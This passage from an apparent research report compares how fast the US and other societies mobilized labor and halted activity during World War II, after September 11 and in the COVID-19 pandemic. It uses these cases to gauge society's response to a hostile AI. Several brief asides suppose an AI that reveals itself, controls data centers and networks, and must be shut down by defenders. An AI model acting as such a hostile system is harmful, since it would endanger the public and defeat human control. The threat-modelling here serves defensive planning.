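The government took much longer to organize civilian labor. Paul McNutt, who ran the Federal Security Agency, raised the matter at a cabinet meeting in early December 1941. The Bureau of the Budget had a plan by February 7. Roosevelt approved it in principle but did not sign it while agency heads and union leaders fought over it. He created the War Manpower Commission, with McNutt as chairman, on April 18, 1942, 132 days after the attack.

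The Commission could issue directives, but at first it controlled neither the draft nor the public employment offices. It gained control of the employment offices in September 1942 and the draft in December, almost a year after Pearl Harbor. Congress took the draft away a year later.

This delay did little damage. Employers kept hiring, and the employment offices filled more than 8 million jobs in fiscal year 1942, up from about 4.5 million two years earlier. The offices were not especially efficient. Their procedures dated from the Depression, when they had to distribute a few jobs among many applicants, and interviewers still filled in long forms when there were more jobs than workers. Many of the best staff left for higher pay in industry.

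The Commission also lost credibility by predicting shortages that didn't happen. It relied on estimates from employers, who habitually overstated how many workers they needed. In July 1943 it forecast that munitions and related industries would need another 1.7 million people by January. Employment in munitions peaked in November at only 300,000 above the July level, and by January it had fallen back to that level.

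### Training people for one task

Skilled metalworkers were already scarce in many areas in the fall of 1940. Employers responded by dividing skilled trades into simpler jobs. A qualified machinist might be able to read a drawing, set up several kinds of machine and check the finished part. A newcomer could learn to repeat one operation on a machine that somebody else had set up. The few fully trained workers could then concentrate on the difficult work and supervise the newcomers.

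Public training had begun before the attack too. From June 1940 the US Office of Education paid vocational schools to run courses for unemployed people who wanted defense jobs and for employees who wanted better skills. The Training Within Industry service, founded that August, advised companies on training supervisors, who then taught their own workers, so a small staff could reach many plants. Short courses worked best for people who already had a related trade, like the car welders who switched to stainless steel.

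High turnover wasted much of this effort because every replacement had to learn the job. Boeing's Seattle plant employed 250,000 people at one time or another between June 1940 and June 1943, but had only 39,000 on its payroll at the end.

### Limits on changing jobs

The Commission tried to keep war workers in their jobs. Starting in Baltimore in August 1942, it persuaded employers in one city after another not to hire workers from other essential plants unless they had a certificate of availability from their old employer or the local employment office. Workers who really wanted to leave could usually get a certificate or get themselves fired. In November 1943, officials refused 2.3 percent of requests for certificates in the San Francisco area and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles.

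On the Pacific coast, where labor shortages were worst, the government introduced a stricter program in September 1943. Local committees ranked plants by urgency and capped each plant's workforce, and the employment offices sent job seekers to the most urgent plants first. Workers kept quitting about as often as before, but the program helped important plants recruit. More significantly, it led the Army and Navy to place some future contracts in regions with more spare labor.

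Supporters of a national service law wanted the government to have the power to assign civilians to jobs, as Britain's did. Unions, employers and farm groups opposed it, and bills introduced in 1943 and 1944 never left committee. In February 1945 the House passed a version covering men of draft age, but Germany was close to defeat by then and the bill failed in negotiations with the Senate.

### Public opinion and strikes

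In Gallup's polls in the first half of 1941, around four in five Americans said they would vote to stay out of the war. Within two weeks of the attack, 97 percent told Gallup they approved of declaring war on Japan. The questions were not identical, since the earlier polls mostly concerned Germany, but the shift was very large. Still, surveys in the spring of 1942 indicated that some 17 million people opposed the prosecution of the war in some way, according to the historian John Morton Blum, whom Gropman cites.

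Labor relations changed just as quickly. A dispute at coal mines owned by steel companies had wrecked the government's mediation board in November 1941. On December 17 Roosevelt brought twelve employers and twelve union officials together in Washington, and within a week they agreed to have no strikes or lockouts during the war. They acted partly out of patriotism, but the unions also had good reason to act before Congress, which was close to passing harsh anti-strike legislation. On January 12, 1942, 36 days after the attack, Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board to settle disputes. Its decisions were final, and the government could seize a plant to enforce them.

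The Board had to compensate unions for giving up strikes. It refused to make everyone in a plant join the union, but it usually required existing members to stay for the length of the contract unless they resigned during a short period at the start. In July 1942 it ruled that wage rates could rise 15 percent above their January 1941 level, to match the increase in living costs up to May 1942. It kept that limit even as prices continued to rise.

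In 1943 the coal miners' union, led by John L. Lewis, demanded more than the formula allowed, and about half a million miners stopped work several times that year. Roosevelt ordered the government to take over the mines in early May, but the miners walked out again in June. Congress then overrode his veto of a law making it a crime to encourage a strike in a plant or mine the government had seized. The miners eventually won a large raise, mostly as payment for time spent traveling underground, which let the Board claim that basic wage rates had not changed.

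Workers lost 13.5 million working days to strikes in 1943, about three times as many as in 1942. That was roughly a quarter of a day per civilian worker. The average understates the danger of a coal strike, because steel mills and power plants depended on coal.

### Anger, wages and idle labor

The strongest statistical case that patriotism led people to work more concerns pay. Hourly wages rose from 64 cents in 1939 to 81 cents in 1944, but taxes and prices rose too. In *Pecuniary Incentives to Work in the U.S. during World War II* (1998), the economist Casey Mulligan calculates that after-tax pay for an hour's work bought less during the war than before or after it, yet people worked much more. He rejects several other financial explanations and is tempted to credit motives other than money, though he notes that nobody had tested them properly.

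McGrattan and Ohanian (1999), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Big Fiscal Shocks*, reply that ordinary economic motives are enough to explain why total hours worked rose by 34 percent, even though the draft cut the labor force by 11 percent. In their model, a government that uses much of the country's output for war leaves households poorer, so they work more and consume less. Higher government spending alone raises civilian hours by about 15 percent in the model, while wages fall by 6 percent. When they add the draft, the actual tax rates, uncertainty about when the war would end and fear of another depression after it, the predicted hours come close to the historical ones. They reached the same conclusion in a later version, *Does Neoclassical Theory Account for the Effects of Big Fiscal Shocks?* (2008).

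Their result shows that the extra work can be explained without patriotism, though patriotism may still have played a part. The model also leaves out the unemployed, because it assumes competitive markets in which households choose how much to work. In 1940, millions of Americans wanted a job and couldn't find one. For them, a job was far better than none, even at a lower real wage than a few years earlier.

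The timing of the changes is more informative than either calculation. Unemployment fell by 5 million in the eighteen months before the attack, when most Americans still wanted to stay out of the war. The share of factory workers who quit in a month was 0.66 percent in January 1940, 1.31 percent in January 1941, 2.36 percent in January 1942 and 4.45 percent in January 1943. It almost doubled every year, with no visible change in the trend after Pearl Harbor. Many people who quit may have gone to more important war jobs, but we would expect the same steady rise if workers were looking for better pay and conditions in an improving labor market. Appeals to duty had little effect once the labor reserves were gone, and by the fall of 1943 door-to-door recruiting campaigns found almost nobody.

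Anger did increase volunteering, which jumped too suddenly for wages to explain. How strongly people responded depended partly on how the government had treated them beforehand. Caprettini and Voth, in *From Welfare to Warfare*, find that more men volunteered and people bought more war bonds where relief spending had been generous in the 1930s. To separate the effect of relief from other local differences, they used droughts and congressional committee seats, which brought some places more money for reasons unrelated to patriotism.

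The attack's main contribution was political. It persuaded Congress to extend the draft and unions to give up strikes within weeks, and it made the shutdown of civilian industries acceptable. Wages, the draft and idle labor then filled most of the jobs. A country with few unemployed people would have to take many more workers from other jobs, perhaps by compulsion. *Allocating Labor Supply* suggests that Congress might have accepted a comprehensive national service law immediately after Pearl Harbor, but the Commission only began discussing one in June 1942, when the chance had probably passed.

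## September 11: a halted air system and a new federal workforce

At 9:42 a.m. on September 11, 2001, staff at the national air traffic command center in Herndon, Virginia, learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Hijackers had already flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. Ben Sliney, the center's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 were in the air, according to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement. The airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., according to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an article based on aviation records in the National Archives.

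Stopping air traffic took a morning. Congress then needed ten weeks to decide that federal employees should screen airline passengers, and hiring them took another year.

### Clearing the sky

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, shut the system down in steps. At about 8:25 a controller in the Boston center heard a hijacker tell the passengers of American Airlines Flight 11 not to move. The plane hit the north tower at 8:46, and a second airliner hit the south tower at 9:03. Within minutes the New York center closed its airspace. At 9:25 a manager at the FAA's command center in Herndon asked headquarters whether to stop takeoffs nationwide. The command center gave the order while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. Seventeen minutes later it ordered planes in the air to land.

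The Department of Transportation initially gave a simpler account, saying that its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered the whole system closed at 9:25, according to the trade magazine AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). In a follow-up, AIN (2007) noted that controllers in New York had begun stopping traffic at 9:06, and that the head of the FAA had told Congress the landing order came at 9:45. The Commission's times are more reliable because its staff worked from recordings and interviews.

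The time of the last landing is less certain. AIN gives an official time of 2:16 p.m. and field reports of 2:07, about two hours later than the records Dwyre used. *We Guide You Home*, by the controllers' union NATCA, gives 700 landings in the first four minutes, 2,800 in the first hour and more than 4,500 within three hours. In McGee's *9/11* (2021), Sliney remembers the first 700 taking ten minutes. The union's figures fit the earlier time for nearly all of the traffic, and the later times may refer to a few late flights. By all these accounts, most aircraft were down long before noon.

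Having one agency control the traffic helped. Herndon could reach the FAA's 22 regional centers, whose controllers were already talking to the pilots. AIN puts the number of controllers at 17,500. They landed planes every day, although they had never landed so many at once at airports the pilots hadn't planned to use. The pilots had every reason to obey, and limited fuel would have forced them to land within hours anyway, whereas a data center can keep running as long as it has power.

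The order was also simple. It grounded every plane, so nobody had to work out which ones were dangerous, and it was safe even when guesses about that were wrong, as some were that morning. At 9:21, more than half an hour after Flight 11 had crashed, the FAA told the military that the plane was still flying toward Washington. Controllers also suspected Delta Flight 1989, which had no hijackers aboard.

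The useful preparation was the radar, the radios and the staff, while written plans contributed little. A plan from 1971 described how to clear civilian aircraft from the sky in a defense emergency, and the FAA had grounded civil traffic at least three times before for military exercises. According to AIN, the officials in charge probably didn't know the plan existed, though their improvised steps closely resembled it. The closure of New York's airspace used a procedure meant mainly for equipment failures.

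The same agency failed when it needed approval from higher up. Its procedure for getting military help with a hijacking assumed the plane would be easy to find, officials would have time to pass a request up to the Pentagon, and the hijackers would want to land. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United Flight 93. The command center replied that people well above it had to decide. At 9:49, the command center raised the matter with headquarters, where an official said everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never made the request, and the plane crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers.

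By contrast, the people on duty made nearly all the traffic decisions without consulting their superiors, according to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen* (2002). Someone who was watching the system already had the authority to stop it, and in this respect Sliney's order resembled the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for AI accidents.

Some flights had to continue, so the command center released medical, military and police aircraft. It recorded details of each one, including the reason for the flight, the route, and the names and Social Security numbers of everyone aboard (AIN, 2007). Each aircraft then received its own radar code. Flights arriving from overseas turned back or landed in Canada.

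Restarting flights was slower, and the FAA did it gradually, beginning two days later. FlightGlobal reported that airports could reopen once they met new security rules, and that Boston's Logan airport, where two of the hijacked flights had started, stayed closed at first. Some private flights resumed on September 14, though not near New York or Washington. According to the FAA, many of its employees worked 14 to 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for the next 45 days.

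### Ten weeks of new authority

Congress approved money and the use of force first, because nearly every member wanted both. The resolution authorizing force passed with one vote against, as the declaration of war on Japan had in 1941.

| Date in 2001 | Days after the attacks | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | 3 | President George W. Bush authorizes a call-up of reservists, initially up to 50,000 |
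| September 18 | 7 | Bush signs $40 billion in emergency funding and the authorization of force |
| September 22 | 11 | Bush signs financial aid for the airlines |
| October 7 | 26 | American and British air strikes on Afghanistan begin |
| October 26 | 45 | Bush signs the Patriot Act, which widens surveillance powers |
| November 19 | 69 | Bush signs the Aviation and Transportation Security Act |

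The war in Afghanistan began quickly because it used forces, aircraft and missiles that already existed. The Taliban governed most of the country and sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. A CIA team entered on September 26 to work with the Taliban's local opponents. Kabul fell on November 13, before the United States had a law on who should screen passengers at American airports.

The aviation law took longest, although no one in Congress opposed better screening. The Senate passed its version unanimously on October 11. Most House Republicans wanted private companies to keep doing the screening under federal supervision, and the two chambers needed another five weeks to agree to use federal employees. People who agree about a threat may therefore act quickly only when they also agree on the remedy.

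### Hiring 56,000 screeners

Until then, airlines had hired private security firms to run the checkpoints. The new law created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it until November 19, 2002, to put federal screeners at passenger checkpoints, and until December 31 to do the same for checked baggage.

The Transportation Security Administration started with 12 employees. It borrowed executives from private companies and other parts of government, and many of them knew little about federal contracting. The fullest account of what followed is *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

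On February 25, 2002, TSA chose NCS Pearson, a company with long experience testing job applicants, to recruit its screeners. Pearson offered to hire 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks for at most $104 million, using its existing offices. It expected to assess about 35,000 people to fill those jobs.

TSA, however, did not yet know how many screeners it needed. It had told bidders to assume between 28,000 and 50,000. Later staffing models called for 60,000 to 90,000, depending partly on how much of the work machines could do. TSA didn't give Pearson a schedule of airports until June 14, nearly seven months after the law passed, because crews hadn't finished redesigning the checkpoints. By July 13, it had only 2,475 passenger screeners at work.

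Hiring then sped up sharply, as output had in the wartime factories. Government Executive's *TSA chief* (2002) reported that the agency had about 26,300 people by September. At the peak that autumn, it hired some 5,000 a week. It met the November deadline with more than 44,000 passenger screeners at 429 airports, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). By the end of December it had hired 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners.

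Pearson processed each candidate in a day. People who passed an online questionnaire took three computer tests and had an interview. Those who did well went straight to physical and medical tests, and anyone who passed these could receive a job offer conditional on background checks. The government received about 1.7 million applications. Pearson assessed 328,000 people and qualified 129,000, most of them in about 13 weeks. Qualified candidates whom TSA didn't hire at once formed a pool of replacements for screeners who quit.

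The contract eventually cost $741 million, seven times the original ceiling. Within a month of signing it, TSA decided that candidates should not have to drive more than two hours, so Pearson set up about 150 temporary assessment centers, many in hotels, instead of using its own offices. Pearson billed about $1.7 million for recruiting 51 screeners at one center, in a resort in Telluride, Colorado. TSA managers also told the company to keep working beyond the contract's scope without approved funding, and the contracting officer did not formally approve the change until September. Auditors later found inadequate documentation for $298 million of Pearson's expenses.

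The hiring was less wasteful than the total cost suggests. Pearson assessed more than nine times as many people as planned, and the cost per person assessed fell from about $3,000 in its bid to about $2,300. The cost per screener hired nearly quadrupled, to about $13,000, because far more candidates failed than Pearson had expected and because TSA wanted a reserve. But these figures don't justify the temporary centers, because TSA never compared their cost with the alternative, and a larger operation should have been cheaper per person.

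Security suffered more directly. TSA planned to check each new screener's fingerprints and compare their name with terrorist watchlists before training began. DHS OIG's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) found that about two-thirds of the screeners in a sample had started work before anyone evaluated their fingerprint results. In February 2003, TSA collected more than 500 boxes of documents from Pearson containing the original forms for over 20,000 screeners. Pearson had never sent these forms to the federal office that was supposed to investigate the screeners.

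At the end of May 2003, more than half the screeners still had at least one background check outstanding. Screeners who failed didn't always leave promptly, and at one airport 12 of 13 kept their access badges for 89 to 255 days after TSA rejected them. The agency also dismissed people by mistake and reinstated 129 of the 309 who challenged their dismissal that spring and summer. It had largely cleared the backlog by October 2003, almost a year after the hiring deadline.

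TSA's head, James Loy, told Congress that the agency had hired at a "wartime mobilization pace" (Government Executive, *TSA chief says screener background checks complete by fall*, 2003). That pace explains why screeners started work before their background checks were complete. But it is a weaker excuse for the poor contracting, since auditors found similar weaknesses in a recruitment contract that TSA awarded in 2016, when it had no such deadline (DHS OIG, *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts*, 2021).

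TSA met the deadline, but in early 2004 the congressional auditors at GAO (now the Government Accountability Office) found staff shortages at some airports and a hiring process too slow to fill them. Installing the screening equipment took longer than hiring the screeners. TSA was supposed to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, but *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003) reports that equipment then covered only about 90 percent. Some of the detectors were the size of a large car, so airports had to rebuild parts of their terminals to fit them.

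TSA also had the advantage that the private screeners stayed in their jobs until federal employees replaced them, airport by airport. Several thousand National Guard troops guarded terminals in the meantime. If the screeners had walked out in November 2001, the country would have had to staff its checkpoints with soldiers for most of a year or close many of them. An AI would have no such overlap if its human workers left on the day it revealed itself.

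### Smallpox vaccine after the anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Five people died, and officials began to worry about smallpox, which, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person. Doctors had eradicated the disease in the 1970s, but some laboratories still held the virus. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972 and had about 15 million doses of vaccine left.

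The government had also signed a contract in September 2000 for 40 million doses of a new vaccine with a company that became part of the British firm Acambis. The first deliveries were due in 2004. After the letters, officials raised the order to 54 million and moved up the delivery date to 2002. On November 28, 2001, they gave Acambis a second contract, worth $428 million, for another 155 million doses by the end of 2002. The 209 million doses, together with existing stocks, would cover the whole population.

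Researchers reported in early 2002 that the old vaccine still worked when diluted to a fifth of its strength, which stretched the existing 15 million doses to about 77 million. The drug company Aventis Pasteur then gave the government more than 75 million doses it had stored for decades. Together, the two supplies could have covered about half the population before the new vaccine was ready.

On December 13, 2002, a little over a year after the second contract, Bush said the country had enough smallpox vaccine for everyone. Much of the speed came from earlier work. The vaccine used a virus strain doctors had relied on for decades, and Acambis had begun developing its version before the attacks. Developers of COVID-19 vaccines had no comparable product to start from in 2020. Regulators did not license the new smallpox vaccine until August 2007, so before then doctors could have given it only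 under special emergency or research rules.

### What people said and what they did

Gallup measured Bush's approval at 51 percent just before the attacks, 86 percent a few days later and 90 percent by late September. People also gave roughly half a million extra units of blood, although the injured needed fewer than 300. The government's first annual survey of volunteering, in September 2002, found that a little over a quarter of people aged 16 and over had volunteered in the past year, but the government has no comparable figure from before the attacks.

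Fewer people changed their jobs. Recruiting offices reported a surge of calls and visits, but the active-duty Army took in 79,585 recruits in the fiscal year after the attacks, only 5 percent more than the 75,855 of the year before. In the weeks after Pearl Harbor, the rate at which white men volunteered for the Army had more than tripled. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Americans in 2001, because the Army tries to land close to a yearly recruiting target, so the total is a poor measure of how many people would have joined a larger force.

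The smallpox program is a clearer test. A majority of Americans told pollsters they would accept the vaccine, but when the government asked about half a million health workers to take it in early 2003, fewer than 40,000 did. Unlike answering a poll, taking the vaccine carried known risks. Reports of heart problems made people more cautious, and no smallpox attack ever came.

People had economic as well as patriotic reasons to submit the 1.7 million applications for screening jobs, which look like the strongest sign of willingness to change work. Private screeners had earned little more than the minimum wage, and the federal jobs offered better pay and benefits when unemployment was close to 6 percent. As in 1940, people looking for work made hiring easier.

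### Why the wider economy kept its old work

The new screeners held fewer than one in 2,000 American jobs. Within weeks of the attacks, airlines had cut more jobs than the screeners would fill, because many people stopped flying. Military spending rose from about 3 percent of national output in 2001 to a little under 4 percent in 2003. The share was many times higher during the Second World War.

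Because al-Qaeda had no air force or tank divisions, officials wanted better intelligence, stronger cockpit doors, guarded airports and some specialized equipment rather than tens of thousands of new aircraft. They could buy most of this without taking steel or workers from other industries. The government had ended car sales in 1942 to save materials, but in September 2001 it feared a deeper recession, and Bush asked Americans to keep taking part in the economy. Carmakers offered interest-free loans, and car sales in October reached a record pace.

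The case therefore provides little evidence of how fast the American economy of 2001 could have converted if it had needed to. It does show that outrage and a nearly unanimous Congress are not enough to reorganize production when factories have nothing new to make in response to the threat.

### The case on the four measures

The recognition lag depends heavily on which sign one counts as the first. Mike McCormick, who ran the New York center, told ABC News that in the final minutes before the second crash, he and his colleagues knew what was coming. FAA documents published in the National Security Archive's *FAA Believed Second 9/11 Plane Heading Towards NY for Emergency Landing* (2005) suggest that not everyone shared this view, since controllers in New York thought the plane might be trying to reach an airport. The second crash is a better date for when people generally recognized the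 threat. Al-Qaeda had been a known enemy since at least August 1998, when it bombed two American embassies.

| Measure | Value for September 11 |
|---|---|
| Recognition lag | about 50 minutes from Flight 11's first missed reply to the second crash; 37 months from the embassy bombings |
| Authorization lag | 22 minutes for the ban on takeoffs and 39 for the order to land; 7 days for emergency funding and the use of force; 69 days for federal screeners |
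| Stopping time | about 2.5 hours from the landing order, or up to 4.5 on other accounts |
| Production time | 12 months from the law to 44,000 passenger screeners; about 12.5 months from the second contract to enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, including old stock |

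## COVID-19: stopping work and moving it home

On December 30, 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, sent hospitals two urgent notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. A business news site reported on one of the notices the next morning, and the World Health Organization (WHO) heard about the outbreak from three separate sources that day. Most governments did not restrict daily life until the second half of March, but much of the world's ordinary activity then stopped within weeks.

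### The lost month

The most careful chronology is in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states. It shows that information traveled quickly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by January 2, WHO alerted all governments on January 5, and a full sequence was public by January 11. On January 20, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus spread from person to person. China locked down Wuhan three days later, when the official count was 830 cases and 25 deaths.

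WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. WHO declared one on January 30, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. This was the strongest alarm WHO could give, but many governments apparently didn't understand that and waited for the word "pandemic," which has no legal meaning in the international health rules. WHO used the word on March 11, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

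The Panel thinks the outbreak already met the conditions for an emergency on January 22, so a faster procedure would have saved about eight days. Governments lost far more time in the 41 days between the emergency declaration and March 11. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" and says most governments waited because they didn't fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than drastic action against a danger of uncertain size.

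Some countries acted early, particularly in East and Southeast Asia, where the 2003 SARS epidemic had led governments to set up clear chains of command for outbreaks. None of the preparedness rankings the Panel examined predicted how countries performed. The United States had the highest overall score on one prominent index, the Global Health Security Index. The rankings gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

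Britain's public inquiry also called February a lost month. Its *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of people would be infected in a reasonable worst case, but they relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) warns that AI systems could cross a dangerous threshold before anyone in authority recognizes it, and that waiting for perfect information could do as much harm as it did in 2020. But by February 2020 governments had plenty of information. They had to choose between certain harm now and an uncertain disaster later, and better monitoring of AI would not by itself help officials facing the same choice.

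### Orders to stay home

Most governments tightened restrictions sharply in the same month, March 2020. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) uses Oxford University's daily record of government policies, which combines closures and restrictions on movement into a stringency index from 0 to 100. At the beginning of March, 90 percent of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90 percent scored between 45 and 95, although most had not yet recorded a COVID-19 death.

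Stay-at-home orders were usually among the last measures governments took, after information campaigns, travel controls and school closures. In April, almost 70 percent of countries had a compulsory order or curfew in at least part of their territory, but some of these were only night curfews, so fewer countries confined people all day. In early April the news agency AFP counted about 3.9 billion people, half the world's population, whose governments had ordered or asked them to stay home.

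California issued the first statewide order in the United States on March 19, and nearly all other states followed within two to three weeks, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*. Redlin (2022) compared 173 countries in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* and found that richer countries responded faster but with milder restrictions, while democracies and countries with stronger institutions introduced lockdowns more slowly.

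Existing public health law let British ministers act quickly, so a lack of legal power did not cause the delay, although Hallett says relying on that law reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. Ministers announced restrictions short of a lockdown on March 16 and ordered people to stay home on March 23. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown. Hallett concludes that imposing it a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to July 1 by about 23,000, or 48 percent. That estimate depends on people complying as well a week earlier, when the virus had killed fewer people and there was less to frighten them.

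American employers cut about 1.4 million jobs in March and more than 20 million in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together that was roughly one job in seven. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to almost 15 percent in April, when nearly four in five of the unemployed said their layoff was temporary.

Governments paid people to stop working. On March 20, Britain promised to cover 80 percent of employees' wages, up to a monthly limit, if their companies kept them on without work. A week later, the United States added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. A government that wanted technicians to walk out of data centers could support them in the same way, as long as its payment systems still worked.

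### People who withdrew before the order

The orders explain only part of the sudden stop. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by 60 percent between the first week of March and the week of April 12, and they were already falling steeply before most of the orders took effect.

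The growing outbreak frightened customers at the same time as it led officials to issue stay-at-home orders, so comparing visits to businesses before and after the orders wrongly attributes nearly the whole decline to them. To separate the two effects, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same local labor market, in the same week, on different sides of a border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. People on both sides faced a similar risk, so a difference in visits should reflect the order.

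The difference was only about 7 of the 60 percentage points, and it was almost the same whether the neighboring area never had an order or introduced one later. Visits fell by 8 percent when the orders began and rose by about 5 percent when governments lifted them. Customers didn't travel farther on average during the orders, as they would have if many had driven across the border to shop.

Fear explains the rest of the pattern better. Visits fell more where more people had died of COVID-19, and customers moved from the busiest stores to quieter ones in the same industry. The orders mainly shifted customers from restaurants and bars to grocers, and from businesses classed as nonessential to essential ones. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, found that orders had similarly modest effects later in the pandemic.

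Other economists disagree. Gupta and colleagues, whom Goolsbee and Syverson cite, attributed 60 percent of the fall in employment to state policies, though they could not rule out that employment began falling before the policies took effect. Evidence from South Korea suggests that policy mattered less, since employment collapsed in badly affected regions even though the country had no large lockdowns.

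The border comparison is also imperfect, because a lockdown may show households how serious an outbreak is, as *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out. If the Illinois order frightened people in Iowa, visits would have fallen on both sides of the river and the comparison would have missed that effect. The 7 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of what legal compulsion added locally, but government action as a whole probably did more. The data also exclude employees and factories, so they are weak evidence of how readily people would leave their jobs.

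### Moving work home

Many people kept working, but from home. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) estimates that full days at home made up about 7 percent of paid workdays in the United States in 2019 and 61.5 percent in May 2020. The share was still 28 percent in June 2023, partly because most workers had found they were more productive at home than they expected.

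The size of the jump is uncertain. The think tank AEI criticizes the researchers for joining their own survey to older government data. Layoffs also inflated the share, because people who lost jobs that can't be done from home, such as waiters, no longer had any paid workdays to count. *Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak*, which uses a separate survey, finds that the share of employed people who worked only from home rose from 7.6 percent to around 30 percent. This measure leaves out people who split their week between home and a workplace, so it should be lower. Even the smaller figure means tens of millions of Americans changed where they worked within about two months.

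Office work could move home because the tools already existed. Video meetings, shared online files and collaboration software had appeared since 2000, and more than 70 percent of American adults had broadband at home by 2018. Companies mostly had to extend what they already used. An office worker sent home in 2000 would have had a telephone, a slow connection and the papers they could carry.

A society fighting a hostile AI might not be able to keep its economy going through remote work. Remote work depends on data centers and communication networks, which the AI might control or the defenders might have to shut down. Office workers might then have to go back to their workplaces and do without much of their software.

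### On site or not at all

About 37 percent of American workers had jobs they could do entirely from home, according to an estimate by the economists Dingel and Neiman that Barrero and colleagues cite. Many others could do some of their tasks remotely. But cooks, drivers, builders, cleaners, security guards, factory workers and most hospital staff had to work on site or not at all.

Officials had to decide which work should continue. On March 19, the day of California's order, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a list of essential workers. It covered the 16 sectors that the government had defined as critical years earlier, including energy, food, water and health care. The list was only advice, but California exempted those sectors from its order, and many other states used the list too. Britain published its own list the same day, initially to decide whose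 children could still go to school. The Office for National Statistics later found that about a third of British workers had such jobs.

People on the lists of essential workers were allowed to keep working, but they could still get sick. New York State's grid operator had dozens of control room staff live on site for weeks to protect them from infection. Outbreaks closed so many slaughterhouses that American beef and pork production had fallen by more than a third by late April. President Donald Trump signed an order on April 28 to keep the plants open, but they could not run normally while many employees were sick or afraid to come in. Shortages of protective equipment contributed to the deaths of health workers, according to the Independent Panel.

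Power and water stayed on, and most people could still buy food, because millions of people kept going to work and accepted a risk of infection that office workers could avoid. Those who went in needed their wages, and many also felt a duty to patients or customers.

The American list included the technicians and engineers who run data centers. In a conflict with an AI, defenders might want those people to stop work, so they would need a different list. The 2020 experience suggests that officials could publish one quickly, although some jobs serve both the AI and the public.

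### More volunteers than tasks

On March 24, 2020, the British government asked for 250,000 volunteers to deliver medicines, drive patients and telephone people isolated at home. About 750,000 signed up within a few days, and organizers paused recruitment to check the applications. The first tasks went out on April 7. Volunteers far outnumbered requests for help, so many waited for weeks without a task.

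Many people were willing to help, but signing up through an app took little effort and most of the tasks carried little risk. Hospitals mainly lacked people with medical training. The Independent Panel found that the health systems that managed better had quickly retrained and reassigned their own staff and brought in medical trainees and retirees as well as volunteers.

### How long people kept it up

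People distanced less as the months passed. In surveys across 14 countries, with almost 239,000 responses between April and November 2020, reported distancing fell by about 15 percent between the first and sixth months of restrictions. Phone data from 124 countries indicate a larger decline, with people giving up about 44 percent of their initial increase in time at home over the same period. Both figures are adjusted for changes in the rules. Adjusting also for death rates, temperature and online searches about the virus reduces the second figure to about 35 percent, so people were partly responding to changing circumstances.

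Distancing recovered slightly toward the end of the year, and mask wearing rose throughout. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, while avoiding friends gets harder over time. The decline in distancing was smaller in countries where people generally trust one another.

A later study in the Netherlands, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, found mostly stable adherence among 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. The results are compatible, since the Dutch surveys began after the largest decline elsewhere. People seem to have relaxed considerably within six months and then kept up a lower level of caution.

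Governments also became slower to react. The Philippines issued its first stay-at-home order at 19 recorded cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500. Phillips and colleagues found similar patterns in most countries. Increased testing accounts for some of the rise, because countries missed most infections in March 2020. But Britain also hesitated in the autumn, when it had better data and ample warning of a second wave. Australia acted earlier each time, issuing successive orders at about 330, 60, 19 and 5 cases a day. It had nearly eliminated the virus, so a brief lockdown could still stop an outbreak.

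### The case on three of the measures

The table dates general recognition to March 11, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, because most governments took concerted action only after that. It also counts the time it took to stop work from that date, because many people stayed home before anyone ordered them to.

| Measure | Value for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Recognition lag | 20 days from the first alerts to China's confirmation of spread between people; 71 days to the pandemic declaration |
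| Authorization lag | 3 days from that confirmation to Wuhan's lockdown; 8 days from the pandemic declaration to California's order and 12 to Britain's |
| Stopping time | about a month from the pandemic declaration to the low point in American customer visits |

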